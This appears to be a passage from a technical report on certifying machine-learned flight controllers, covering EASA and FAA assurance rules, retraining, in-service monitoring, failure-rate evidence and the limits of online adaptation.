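The argument works only if the monitor and backup are independent of the learned controller and its sensors. A failure of the learned controller alone must also have effects no worse than Level C allows. If each handover near the ground causes a dangerous drop in altitude, the lower level is not justified. EASA does not reduce a network's level just because it is part of a larger system, so the applicant would have to make this case in the safety assessment.

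Reinforcement learning would still fall outside the draft standard. An applicant could try to get around this by recording the commands of a reinforcement-learned policy and training a second network to imitate them. The second network would use supervised learning, as the ACAS Xu networks did when they learned from a table. But learning assurance requires correct labels, and here the labels are the first policy's commands, so the applicant would still have to show that those commands are safe.

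For now, the most practical applications give learning the least authority. Engineers can submit for certification a gain schedule tuned on the ground by reinforcement learning, or an advisory function that follows the Collins precedent. Adding a clipped, learned correction to a conventional controller would be more ambitious.

### Military aircraft

Military aircraft can follow a separate route. In the United States, each armed service decides whether its aircraft are airworthy, and its commanders can accept risks that a civil regulator would not accept for passengers. This flexibility helped the X-62A fly learned agents before the civil standards were ready.

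Military approval still requires evidence. In guidance on testing AI-enabled systems, the US Department of Defense (2025) warns that sensitivity to small input changes, opaque models and frequent revisions make it hard to generalise results from particular tests. It recommends involving test teams before the design is settled.

A civil applicant could use military flight data to validate a simulator or improve a monitor, but a military approval does not replace a civil one. An airline could not, for instance, rely on the X-62A's flight record to support a controller that lacks that aircraft's protections.

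### Retraining an approved controller

US rules classify a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. All other changes are major and need closer review. Retraining a flight controller would probably count as major, because retraining can alter the controller's response in any condition.

For conventional software, engineers do a change impact analysis to decide which tests to repeat. If they change only the landing-gear warning, they may not need to retest the cruise function. A neural network's functions aren't separate in this way. Retraining it on icing data changes weights that it also uses in clear air, so engineers need to repeat tests and proofs across the operating domain.

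Engineers can reduce the work of checking a retrained policy by automating the tests and comparing the old and new policies in the same conditions. A design with a monitor and backup may also need fewer new assurance activities, as the NASA air-taxi study found. However, engineers must check that the retrained policy does not reach the monitor's boundary faster or more often than the old one did.

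Changing the flight computer can affect a learned controller even if its weights stay the same. A new processor might round numbers differently or deliver commands later, and the extra delay could reduce the control loop's phase margin. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects an impact analysis when the hardware or software platform changes.

### Monitoring in service

The need for evidence continues after approval. EASA's paper for Asia-Pacific regulators recommends asking applicants how they will detect and manage declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour after deployment. For a flight controller, engineers could compare the measured response with the simulator's prediction. A slow increase in elevator lag, for example, might be a sign of wear that training did not include.

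EASA also wants recordings to support safety monitoring and accident investigations. For a frozen feedforward policy, engineers can reproduce every command from its recorded inputs. For a policy with memory, they also need its recorded internal values, or a complete record of its inputs since the controller was switched on, because the weights and current sensor readings may not be enough to reproduce a command.

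Service experience can quickly support modest failure-rate claims. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 300,000 hours in about five weeks. If no failures occur in that time, the rule of three supports a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. Demonstrating the target for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per hour, would take the same fleet 1,000 years without a failure. If engineers retrain the policy every six months, no version accumulates more than 1.5 million hours, which supports only a rate below 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

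According to the blog summary, Proposed Issue 03 would also allow "shadow operations" to gather real-world data. In these operations, the learned system can process live measurements while the existing system stays in command. This works well for an altitude adviser, because engineers can compare its recommendations with the pilot's choices. It is less informative for a flight controller, because the learned controller's commands never reach the elevator, so engineers cannot observe an oscillation that the controller would cause.

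The blog summary describes another proposal, called net safety benefit, which would lower a system's assurance level by one step if the system made operations safer overall. An EASA board would decide whether to allow the reduction, which would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. An applicant for a fault-tolerant controller would need stronger evidence than the accident statistics researchers usually cite.

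### Online adaptation

EASA, the FAA and the joint standard all exclude online adaptation for now. The difficulty is partly legal, because a regulator approves a type design and each aircraft must conform to it. Two aircraft that leave the factory with identical adaptive controllers may have different parameters after their first flight. The applicant would need to define the learning rule and the permitted range of parameters as part of the approved design, then show that every combination of parameters the controller can reach is safe.

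Resetting the controller after each flight, as the Citation team did after each trial, would stop differences from accumulating but would not prevent dangerous adaptation within a flight. Engineers could also limit how far the parameters can change, but a limit strict enough for a healthy aircraft may remove the benefit of adaptation for a damaged one.

A gain limit that keeps a healthy aircraft safe can slow a damaged aircraft's recovery. In the simple loop de/dt = −b·k·e, e is the error, b is control effectiveness and k is the gain. Suppose that delay makes the aircraft oscillate if b·k exceeds 1 per second. A healthy aircraft has b = 1, so its gain can be at most 1. If damage reduces b to 0.1, the controller needs a gain of 10 to restore the original response. A fixed limit of 1 is safe in both cases, but the damaged aircraft corrects errors at a tenth of the normal speed. A limit of 10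 allows full recovery, but the healthy aircraft is safe only if the controller never mistakes it for a damaged one.
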